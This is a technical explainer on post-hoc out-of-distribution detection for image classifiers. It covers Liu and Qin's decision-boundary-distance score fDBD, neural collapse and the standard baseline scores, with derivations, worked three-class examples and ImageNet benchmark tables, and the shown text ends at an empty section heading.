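# Out-of-distribution scores based on decision-boundary distance and class-weight alignment

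## What an out-of-distribution score reads from a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that don't come from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where OOD inputs are pictures of things that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score is too low. Many such scores are post-hoc, meaning they need only an already trained network, with no retraining and no examples of OOD data. Litian Liu and Yao Qin proposed two post-hoc scores, fDBD and NCI. fDBD, from *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2024), measures how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. NCI, from *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*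 (2023), measures how well the network's internal representation of an input lines up with the weights of the predicted class.

Such scores are needed because a classifier can be very confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. The network assigned a photograph of a house number to one of these classes with a confidence of 0.99, although none of them is a digit. Its confidence for a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph was 1.0.

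The classifier assigns every input to one of its ten classes because its last layer outputs one number per class and the prediction is the class with the largest number. It has no output for "none of these". Turning the ten numbers into probabilities does not help, because the probabilities must sum to 1 whatever the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

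### Features, weights and logits

A classifier of this kind has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the input x into a vector h, the penultimate feature, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Then a single linear layer turns h into one number per class. For class c it holds a weight vector w_c, as long as h, and a bias b_c, and it computes the logit

z_c = w_c·h + b_c.

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A decision boundary is the set of features at which the prediction switches from one class to another.

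The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Dividing top and bottom by the largest exponential gives a more revealing form,

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−margin)),

where the sum runs over the other classes and a margin is the predicted class's logit minus the other class's logit. So the confidence depends on the margins and on nothing else. Suppose one logit is 11 and the other nine are 4. Every margin is 7 and the confidence is 0.992. Now subtract 4 from all ten logits, leaving one at 7 and nine at 0. The confidence is still 0.992, though the network's response to the second input was weaker across the board. Something close to this happened with the house number.

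A post-hoc score can use h, the weights and biases, the logits, and sometimes statistics of the training features. In each case, the detector accepts an input as ID if its score is at least a threshold τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Papers differ on whether a higher score suggests ID or OOD. Here it always suggests ID, and distances are negated to fit this convention.

### Grading a detector

Researchers evaluate a score on a mix of test images known to be ID or OOD. For example, twenty ID images might have the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, one each, and four OOD images might have scores of 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 8.5.

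AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. The example has 20 ID images and 4 OOD images, which make 80 pairs. The lowest-scoring OOD image scores below all 20 ID images, and the other three score below 19, 17 and 12 of them. The ID image therefore scores higher in 68 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. Random scores would give about 50%.

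FPR95, short for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an accepted OOD image, and a lower FPR95 is better. Here, a threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images and two of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC can change while FPR95 stays the same. If the highest-scoring OOD image had scored 2.5 instead of 8.5, AUROC would be 92.5% and FPR95 would still be 50%.

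Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when one group is much larger than the other, a detector can be accurate by always guessing the larger group. With 1,000 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. AUROC avoids this problem, but neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare OOD inputs are. On the same 1,010 inputs, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% rejects 50 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, so ten in every eleven rejections are false alarms.

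Three ID datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, and many of its classes look alike. The OOD images come from other collections. OpenOOD, a public benchmark that Liu and Qin follow in the NCI paper, sorts these collections into near-OOD, whose classes closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, whose classes clearly differ:

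| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (species), Textures, OpenImage-O |

The fDBD paper's CIFAR-10 average covers a different selection of datasets (SVHN, iSUN, Places365 and Textures) and includes no near-OOD set, so the two papers' averages cannot be compared directly.

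Whether a dataset counts as "far" depends on which dataset the classifier was trained on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the distance between datasets with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space, and clustered the results into near, mid and far. SVHN was mid for classifiers trained on the CIFAR datasets and far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

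### Six baseline scores

New detectors have to beat a fairly stable group of older ones. Three of these use only the logits.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the softmax confidence, max_c p_c. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They observed that this confidence tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, which is enough for detection even if the confidence is not an accurate probability.

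**Maximum logit** is max_c z_c. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes. If a photograph of a dog gives two breeds a logit of 15 each, the softmax confidence is at most 0.5, which can make the image look out-of-distribution, while the maximum logit is still 15. A drawback, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, is that the score ignores every class but the top one.

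**Energy** takes all the logits into account:

Energy = log Σ_c exp(z_c).

The Energy score is a softened maximum of the logits. It exceeds the largest logit by at most log C for C classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. In the worked example above, it falls from 11.01 to 7.01 while the confidence stays the same. For the real pair of images, Liu and colleagues report 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and 7.11 for the house number. They also show that the logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the Energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the confidence loses much of the signal when one is subtracted from the other.

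The standard training loss, like the softmax, does not change when all logits shift by the same amount, so the loss alone does not determine the overall level that Energy measures. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' further argument that training aligns Energy with the probability density of the inputs, and the case for Energy therefore depends on how trained networks behave in practice.

Papers differ on the sign of the energy score. In the convention borrowed from physics, energy is the negative of the expression above and a high value suggests OOD, as in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Liu and Qin give the negative form in the appendices of both their papers but state that lower scores indicate OOD, which is true only of the positive form.

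Two more baselines ignore the logits and compare h with the features of the training set.

**Mahalanobis** comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S that all classes share, then score an input by its distance to the closest class:

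max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where ID features of the same class vary little. Gaussian features are a reasonable guess for a softmax network because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance yield class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, but this does not prove that the features are Gaussian. The full method of Lee and colleagues also adds a small perturbation to each input and combines scores from several layers, so a result labelled "Mahalanobis" may come from the full method or from the distance alone.

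**KNN**, short for k-nearest neighbours, drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale every training feature to length 1 and store it. A new input gets the score

−‖u − u_(k)‖₂, with u = h/‖h‖₂,

where u_(k) is the k-th closest stored feature. The rescaling discards the length of h, so KNN compares directions only.

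**ViM**, or virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first shift the features so that the biases drop out of the logits. They then find the subspace in which the training features mostly lie, and measure the length r of whatever part of a new feature sticks out of it. Multiplied by a constant κ, which brings it to the scale of the ordinary logits, this residual becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, in effect the missing "none of these". The score is minus that class's softmax probability:

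−exp(κr) / (exp(κr) + Σ_c exp(z_c)).

ViM ranks inputs in the same order as Energy − κr, where the κr term penalizes features that point in directions hardly present in the training data.

### Retraining, stored models and tuning

All six baselines are post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained classifier's parameters unchanged. Papers often list this property with two others that are easy to confuse with it. An "auxiliary-model-free" detector doesn't need a second model built from training features, and a "hyperparameter-free" detector has no settings to choose or tune before use.

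| Score | Taken from training data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | none |
| Maximum logit | nothing | none |
| Energy | nothing | none in its usual form |
| Mahalanobis | class means, shared covariance | none in the basic form; perturbation size and layer weights in the full form |
| KNN | every rescaled training feature | k |
| ViM | principal subspace, constant κ | dimension of the subspace |

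Whether a score needs tuning is separate from whether it needs a fitted model. Basic Mahalanobis depends on a fitted model but has nothing to tune. ODIN, a refinement of maximum softmax probability, has no fitted model but needs a temperature and a perturbation size, which Liu and Qin set to 1,000 and 0.0014. A rule of thumb can also replace the search for a good setting. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), for example, sets ViM's subspace to 1,000 dimensions for features with 2,048 or more entries, 512 for mid-sized features and half the feature length for smaller ones.

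Liu and Qin call fDBD "auxiliary-model-free", but it still needs the training mean μ, the average of h over the training set. For a network with 2,048 features, μ is 2,048 numbers, while a full KNN store for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images holds about 2.6 billion. NCI also uses μ, and its complete form has one weight to choose.

Every detector needs a threshold τ, even one described as "hyperparameter-free". It can be set with ID data alone, by computing the score on a set of ID inputs and placing τ so that a chosen share of them passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this for KNN by sorting the neighbour distances of n reference inputs and cutting at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of ID inputs one is willing to reject by mistake. This controls only false alarms, not how many OOD inputs pass, because that depends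 on inputs not yet seen.

### Neural collapse

The NCI score starts from a regularity in how classifiers arrange their features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they classified the training set without error, pushing the loss towards zero. Across three families of network and seven image datasets, four things happened together. With μ_c for the mean feature of class c and μ for the overall mean:

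1. Classes tighten. Features of the same class converge on their class mean, so the variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
2. The centred class means μ_c − μ approach equal length and equal angles to one another, as far apart as equal angles allow. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).
3. Each weight vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean μ_c − μ. Papyan and colleagues call this self-duality.
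4. The class with the largest logit becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

An ETF spreads C vectors of length 1 as far apart as possible while keeping the cosine between every pair the same. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)·cosine. This cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot be lower than −1/(C − 1), and an ETF reaches that bound. The angle between any two class vectors is therefore 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten, and just over 90° for a thousand.

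Self-duality is the most important property for what follows because it links the weights, which anyone with the network can read, to the region where training features cluster. NCI's score, pScore, measures alignment with those weights.

However, neural collapse is a limit that ordinary networks only approach. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 epochs, on balanced classes and without data augmentation. A more serious problem for a detector is that the four properties describe training images, while a detector works on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features often collapsed on training images but not on test images. This is to be expected, they argue, because if every new image landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, the features of a network trained on ten examples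 would be enough to build a perfect classifier.

Liu and Qin accept this point and report that neither of their two main test networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, had fully collapsed. They rely on the weaker hypothesis that features of new ID images move further towards this geometry than features of OOD images do, because the network was never trained on OOD images. Since training and test features differ, training images are also likely to score higher than new ID images. A threshold τ that passes 95% of the training set may well reject more than 5% of new ID images, so it is safer to set τ on held-out ID images.

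## Measuring the distance from a feature to a decision boundary

fDBD rests on the idea that a prediction should be harder to overturn for an ID input than for an OOD one. Liu and Qin measure this difficulty in the space of penultimate features. For an input with feature h, they define the distance to class c as the length of the smallest change to h that makes the classifier output c:

D(h, c) = inf { ‖h′ − h‖₂ : the classifier outputs c at h′ }.

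Here c is any class other than the predicted one, and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. The definition uses an infimum (the greatest lower bound) because the closest point lies on the boundary, where c only ties with the predicted class. Each input has one distance for each c, which gives nine in a CIFAR-10 classifier and 999 in an ImageNet one. fDBD later averages these distances and divides the result by the deviation of h from the training mean.

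### Why there is no simple formula

The network predicts class c when the logit for c exceeds the other C − 1 logits. Because the last layer is linear, each inequality confines h to one side of a flat surface, or hyperplane. The region of feature space that satisfies all the inequalities is the region of class c, and it is a convex polyhedron, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *DeepFool* for linear classifiers in general.

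With two classes there is one inequality, and elementary geometry gives the distance. With more classes, the closest point of the region may lie on a flat face, or on an edge or corner where several hyperplanes meet, and one cannot tell in advance which hyperplanes it lies on. Bottenmuller, Magaud and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Distance to Convex Polyhedra and Application to Class Representation*, conclude that no usable explicit formula exists for the general case of a point outside a polyhedron. A computer can still find the distance by solving a quadratic programme, which minimises the squared distance subject to linear inequalities. The running time of their own exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of hyperplanes, though they found it fast for up to about thirty. A region has at most nine hyperplanes in a CIFAR-10 classifier and up to 999 in an ImageNet classifier.

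Liu and Qin give a different reason for the lack of a formula: the region of class c is in general non-convex. This is wrong for a linear last layer, whose regions are always convex. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy many inequalities at once. Convexity matters in practice because it guarantees a single closest point that standard solvers can find.

### The closed form

Liu and Qin's way round the problem is to drop all the inequalities except one. Let a be the predicted class. Instead of requiring c to beat every class, they require only that it beat a. The margin of a over c is

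m_c = (w_a − w_c)·h + (b_a − b_c).

A change δ to the feature closes this margin when (w_a − w_c)·δ = −m_c. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least m_c / ‖w_a − w_c‖₂ long. A change of exactly that length suffices if it points straight from w_a towards w_c. The estimate is therefore

D̃(h, c) = m_c / ‖w_a − w_c‖₂.

This is a lower bound on the true distance, so D̃(h, c) ≤ D(h, c) for every c. Every feature at which the classifier outputs c is also one at which c beats a. Dropping the other inequalities therefore enlarges the set of allowed destinations, and the closest point in the enlarged set cannot be further away.

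For the class with the smallest estimate, the bound is exact. Call that class c*, and let p be the point where the shortest path from h reaches the tie between a and c*. Suppose some third class k had a higher logit than a at p. Since a was ahead of k at h, k must have drawn level with a somewhere along the path, at a distance from h shorter than D̃(h, c*). But then k would have had a smaller estimate than c*, which contradicts the choice of c*. So no third class is ahead at p, and the slightest step beyond it makes the classifier output c*. (If two classes share the smallest estimate exactly, the argument can fail for one of them, but that is a coincidence one can ignore in practice.)

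Liu and Qin state in their theorem that the estimate "tightly" bounds the distance from below. Here, "tightly" means that the estimate equals the distance for one class per input, the one with the nearest boundary. The theorem does not limit how far the estimates for other classes may fall below the true distances.

### A three-class example

Take a classifier with two features, three classes, no biases, and weight vectors

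w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (−1, √3), w₃ = (−1, −√3).

These have equal lengths and lie 120° apart, so they form a small ETF. The difference between any two has length √12, or 3.464. At h = (1, 1.5) the logits are 2, 1.598 and −3.598, so the classifier predicts class 1. The margins are 0.402 over class 2 and 5.598 over class 3, and dividing both by 3.464 gives distance estimates of 0.116 and 1.616.

| Feature | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Distance from h |
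|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = (1, 1.5) | 2.000 | 1.598 | −3.598 | 0 |
| (0.900, 1.558), nearest tie of classes 1 and 2 | 1.799 | 1.799 | −3.598 | 0.116 |
| (−0.400, 0.692), nearest tie of classes 1 and 3 | −0.799 | 1.598 | −0.799 | 1.616 |
| (0, 0), closest point of class 3's region | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.803 |

The estimate for class 2 is exact, as the proof implies. The estimate for class 3 is the distance to a point where classes 3 and 1 have equal logits, but class 2 has a much higher logit there, so the classifier outputs class 2. To reach class 3's region, the feature must move to a point where class 3's logit also matches class 2's. That region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and both of its edges lead away from h, so the tip is the closest point. Its distance from h is √3.25, or about 1.803, so the estimate is about 10% too low.

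Classes 1 and 3 tie along a straight line through the origin, but class 2 scores higher than both on half of it. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) distinguishes such a surface of ties from the "effective" decision boundary, the part of the surface where no third class scores higher. The closed form gives the distance to the whole surface.

### How far the estimate can fall short

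The equal angles in the example let us tell when an estimate is exact. In an ETF, the weight vector of any third class has the same dot product with w_a as with w_c. Moving h straight towards the tie between a and c therefore leaves every other logit unchanged, while the logits of a and c meet at their midpoint. The estimate for c is exact if this midpoint is at least as high as all the other logits. Class 3 in the example fails this condition because its midpoint is −0.799, far below class 2's logit of 1.598.

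A confident prediction easily meets this condition. If the predicted class has a logit of 11 and the other nine have 4, each halfway value is 7.5 and all nine estimates are exact. If two dog breeds have logits of 15 and 14 and every other class has 0, only the estimate for the second breed is exact. The other classes have halfway values of 7.5, while the second breed's logit stays at 14.

Equal angles also limit the error. In an ETF, the length of the shortest feature change is proportional to the length of the logit change it produces. The worst case for class c is that all the other classes tie for first place, a gap L above it. The estimate assumes that a falls by L/2 and c rises by L/2, which gives a squared length of L²/2. In fact c has to rise by L(C − 1)/C while each of the others falls by L/C, for a squared length of L²(C − 1)/C. The ratio of the estimate to the true distance is then

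√( C / (2(C − 1)) ),

or 0.87 for three classes, 0.75 for ten, and never less than 0.707. With such weights no estimate is more than about 29% too low.

Real weight vectors only approach an ETF, and without equal angles there is no limit on how far the closed form can fall below the true distance. Suppose a classifier has a single feature h and three classes with weights 1, 0 and −1 and biases 0, −0.5 and 0. The middle class always has a logit of −0.5, and one of the other two always has a logit of 0 or more, so the classifier never outputs the middle class. The true distance to that class is therefore infinite, but the closed form gives 1.5 at h = 1. This underestimation probably does little harm to detection, because it mostly lowers the estimates for inputs with a strong runner-up class, which are more often OOD than confidently classified inputs.

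### Accuracy and cost in practice

Liu and Qin tested the accuracy of the closed-form estimate on a trained network by comparing it with an iterative search. They used Carlini and Wagner's adversarial attack, which looks for a small change that makes a classifier output a chosen class, and applied it to features instead of images. The attack succeeded in almost every case. Any feature it finds is at least as far away as the closest feature that produces the chosen class, so the attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, while the closed form gives a lower bound. The two differed by less than 1.5%, so the closed form was within 1.5% of the true distance.

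This is good evidence that the estimate is usually close. However, Liu and Qin do not say whether 1.5% is an average or a maximum, and they give no separate figure for ImageNet, where strong runners-up should be more common because its classes are similar. An individual estimate can be 10% off even in the three-class example, so it is safer to treat 1.5% as a typical error than as an upper limit.

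The estimate takes very little computation. The network has already produced the logits, so each margin takes one subtraction. The lengths ‖w_a − w_c‖₂ do not depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and look them up afterwards. There are 45 different lengths for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. The open-source implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.fdbd* computes them during set-up by forming every difference vector at the same time. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, these vectors contain about two billion numbers, which take up 8 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Computing the lengths from dot products of the weight vectors would avoid this memory use.

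On a Tesla T4 graphics processor, Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the closed-form estimate. The iterative attack took 992.2 milliseconds per image and per class, or almost nine seconds per image for all nine other classes. This comparison somewhat favours the closed form, because the attack is a general method for non-linear networks and ran for up to 500 iterations in this test. A quadratic programming solver would be a more natural comparison because it would use the fact that the boundaries are flat. It would still have to solve a separate problem for every image and class, whereas the closed form needs only a subtraction and a division.

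### Earlier uses of the normalised margin

Dividing a margin by the length of a weight vector is much older than fDBD. A support vector machine (SVM) for two classes separates them with one hyperplane, w·x + b = 0, and the distance of an input x from it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, describe how this "geometric margin" serves as a measure of confidence. According to Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), SVMs that learn to separate many classes in a single optimisation date back to 1998 and 1999. In such an SVM, the boundary between classes a and c is again where two linear functions are equal, so w_a − w_c replaces w in the distance formula.

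Liang and colleagues also define a geometric margin for many classes, but theirs compares distances to the hyperplanes where single logits are zero, and the prediction does not generally change there. They divide each logit by the length of its own weight vector and subtract the second-largest result from the largest. In the three-class example this gives 0.201, although a change of 0.116 is enough to alter the prediction.

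The expression in Liu and Qin's theorem also appears in *DeepFool*, a paper on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute m_c / ‖w_a − w_c‖₂ for every other class c and take the smallest value as the shortest distance out of the predicted class's region. This distance is exact because a point leaves the region once it violates any one of the region's inequalities, and Liu and Qin's bound is exact for the nearest boundary for the same reason. A deep network is not linear in its input pixels, so *DeepFool* replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

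Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the same ratio to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction, and noted that the guarantee is exact for linear classifiers. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used it in a training loss that pushes features away from the boundaries, both at the input and in hidden layers. They define the distance to a class as the smallest change that produces a tie with that class, whether or not a third class scores higher there. Under this definition, the closed form is exact for every class at the penultimate layer, because everything after that layer is linear.

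Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) used these distances in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* to predict how much accuracy a network loses between training and test images. They noticed that distances in hidden layers depend on an arbitrary scale. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, doubling the output of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes no predictions but doubles every distance measured between the two layers. They therefore divided the distances by the overall spread of the training features. fDBD's division by the deviation of h removes the same arbitrary factor, although Liu and Qin introduced the division for another reason.

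### Features are not images

The distance D(h, c) is a length in feature space and does not measure how much an image would have to change to cross the boundary. *DeepFool* found that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, changed its prediction after perturbations that averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image, taken as a vector of pixel values. These were ordinary test images, so an ID image can be very close to a boundary in pixels even if its feature is far from one. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the features of most such altered images ended up much closer to the features of real images from the attacker's chosen class than to where they started. A large distance in feature space therefore does not protect against someone who can alter the image.

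The reverse step, from a feature to an image, may be impossible. Security researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains that there is no general way to turn a changed feature vector back into a real object. For some networks, it is easy to identify features that no image can produce. In a ResNet, the type of network in Liu and Qin's main tests, h is an average of ReLU outputs, so none of its entries can be negative. If the same were true in the three-class example, class 3's region would contain only the origin, where all three classes tie.

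Restricting the search to features that real images can produce leaves fewer candidate points, so the distance can increase but not decrease. The closed form is still a lower bound on the restricted distance, but it may no longer be exact, even for the nearest boundary.

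## From boundary distances to the fDBD score

To turn the boundary distances into one score per image, Liu and Qin average them and divide the result by the deviation, the distance from the feature to the training mean μ:

fDBD(h) = [ (1 / (C − 1)) · Σ D̃(h, c) ] / ‖h − μ‖₂.

The sum runs over the C − 1 classes that the network did not predict, and D̃(h, c) is the closed-form distance to class c.

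### The algorithm

Two steps prepare a trained network for use:

1. Pass the training images through the network and average their penultimate features to get μ.
2. Compute ‖w_a − w_c‖₂ for every pair of classes and store the results.

Each new image then takes five steps:

3. Run the network to get h and the logits. The class with the largest logit is a.
4. Subtract every other logit from the logit of a, and divide each difference by the stored length for that pair.
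5. Average the C − 1 results.
6. Divide the average by ‖h − μ‖₂.
7. Accept the image as ID if the score is at least τ, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The number of operations in steps 4 and 5 is proportional to the number of classes, and in step 6 to the length of h. For an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features, these steps take a few thousand operations per image, while the network itself takes several billion.

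Step 6 is undefined when h equals μ. The pytorch-ood implementation avoids this by treating any deviation below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸. (It also returns the negative of the score, because a high value in that library suggests OOD.) Unless all the boundaries meet at μ, the score also grows without limit as h approaches μ, because the deviation shrinks toward zero while the average distance does not. The detector then accepts the image even if it is OOD. This should be rare, since features in hundreds of dimensions seldom come very close to their mean.

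### Why the score divides by the deviation

Liu and Qin arrived at the division by grouping images with similar deviations. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, the average boundary distance increased with deviation for both ID and OOD images. OOD images far from μ therefore had about the same average distance as ID images close to μ, and could not be distinguished from them by the average alone. ID and OOD images were much easier to separate within a single group.

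The three-class example from the previous section shows the same effect. Its weight vectors are (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3), with no biases, and we can put μ at the origin. The network assigns all three features below to class 1:

| Feature | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 | Average | Deviation | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| (1, 1.5) | 0.116 | 1.616 | 0.866 | 1.803 | 0.480 |
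| (2, 3) | 0.232 | 3.232 | 1.732 | 3.606 | 0.480 |

The feature (1, 0) is a clear case of class 1, because it points in the same direction as w₁ and is equally far from both boundaries. The feature (2, 3) is ambiguous, with logits of 4 for class 1 and 3.196 for class 2, but its average distance is twice as large because it is so far from the boundary with class 3. Dividing by the deviation from μ reverses the order, giving 0.480 for (2, 3) and 0.866 for (1, 0). The feature (1, 1.5) is just as ambiguous as (2, 3) but half as far from μ. Its average distance equals that of (1, 0), so only the division distinguishes these two features.

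All the boundaries in this example pass through μ, so doubling h − μ doubles both the feature's average distance to the boundaries and its deviation from μ. The score therefore depends only on the direction of h from μ. For class 1, it falls from 0.866 along w₁ to 0.433 on the boundary with class 2 or class 3. It stays above zero there because the feature is still some distance from the other boundary.

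### What the division adds on ImageNet

Liu and Qin measured the effect of the division, which they call regularisation, on a ResNet-50 with 76.65% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared three scores: the average distance alone, the deviation alone, and fDBD. The ID images were the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places, after removal of classes that overlap with ImageNet. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95:

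| OOD set | Average distance | Deviation | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.51 / 53.87 | 47.84 / 99.32 | 93.67 / 40.24 |
| SUN | 85.55 / 63.57 | 58.59 / 97.81 | 86.97 / 60.60 |
| Places | 83.05 / 68.65 | 58.95 / 96.94 | 84.27 / 66.40 |
| Textures | 86.79 / 53.62 | 41.92 / 99.59 | 92.12 / 37.19 |

(The paper's main results give an FPR95 of 37.50 instead of 37.19 for fDBD on Textures.)

The division improved both measures on all four sets. Still, the boundary distances account for most of the detection performance, reaching an average AUROC of 86.5 alone, compared with 89.3 for fDBD.

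AUROC rose by 5.3 points on Textures and 3.2 on iNaturalist, but by only 1.4 on SUN and 1.2 on Places. The deviation column may explain the difference. If a higher deviation is treated as a sign of ID, as with the other scores, an AUROC below 50 means that OOD images tend to lie further from μ than ID images. This is the case for Textures and iNaturalist, so dividing by the deviation tends to lower OOD scores relative to ID scores. On SUN and Places, OOD images tend to lie closer to μ, so the division raises some of their scores relative to those of ID images. Four OOD sets and one network are not enough to establish this pattern, but if it holds, the division could worsen detection where OOD features lie much closer to μ than ID features do.

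Removing differences in magnitude also helps a different kind of detector. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales features to a common length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and reports that this consistently improves FPR95 across 44 ImageNet models. The method uses the length of h measured from the origin, so its success only indirectly supports dividing by the distance from μ.

### How many boundaries to average

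Averaging over all the other classes gives the nearest boundary no special weight. To test this choice, Liu and Qin averaged only the k smallest distances for each image and divided by the deviation as before. With k = 1, the score uses only the nearest boundary, while k = 9 on CIFAR-10 and k = 999 on ImageNet give the full fDBD score. Detection improved on both benchmarks as k increased.

This is a little surprising, because in the three-class example the distance to the nearest boundary separates the clear feature from the ambiguous one more sharply than the average does. With k = 1, (1, 0) scores 0.866 and (2, 3) scores 0.064. A likely explanation is that many ID images are also ambiguous. A photograph of a dog that could be either of two breeds is close to one boundary and far from most of the others. A score based on the nearest boundary would tend to flag it as OOD, whereas in the full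 average that boundary is only one of 999 terms. On ImageNet, then, fDBD mostly measures how far the predicted class stands out from the other classes in general, and it is not very sensitive to a near tie between two classes.

The more distant boundaries carry information of their own. Liu and Qin compared ID and OOD images rank by rank, from the nearest boundary to the furthest, on two CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network. ID features tended to be further from the boundary at every rank they plotted.

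*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches the opposite conclusion about its own score, LogitGap, which is also built from differences between logits. It argues that classes unrelated to the image contribute little information and add more noise as the number of classes grows. LogitGap therefore keeps only the N largest logits, and N must be chosen. LogitGap does not divide by weight distances or by the deviation, which may explain the disagreement. fDBD averages over all classes and so has no N to choose, but the evidence that this is also the best choice comes from one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts fDBD to language models, where the number of classes is much larger because each token in the vocabulary is a class.

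### Why distance grows with deviation

Liu and Qin also support the score with three theoretical results. Two of them concern an idealised classifier with C equally common classes. The features of class i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i and the same standard deviation σ in every direction and for every class. The class means form an ETF centred on the origin, so the overall mean μ is zero. The classifier predicts the class with the largest μ_i·h, so every boundary passes through the origin.

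By Proposition 5.1, the average distance to the nearest boundary, taken over all features at a given deviation r, increases with r. The proof uses the fact that moving a feature twice as far from the origin in the same direction doubles its distance to every boundary. This makes the average proportional to r, as is the average over all boundaries that fDBD uses.

This argument requires all the boundaries to meet at μ, but it doesn't use the Gaussians. In a real network, the boundaries all meet at μ only if all the logits are equal there. Otherwise, as a feature moves away from μ in a fixed direction and its predicted class stays the same, its average distance to the boundaries changes linearly from a nonzero value. Dividing by the deviation then removes only part of the dependence on it.

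### ID and OOD features at the same deviation

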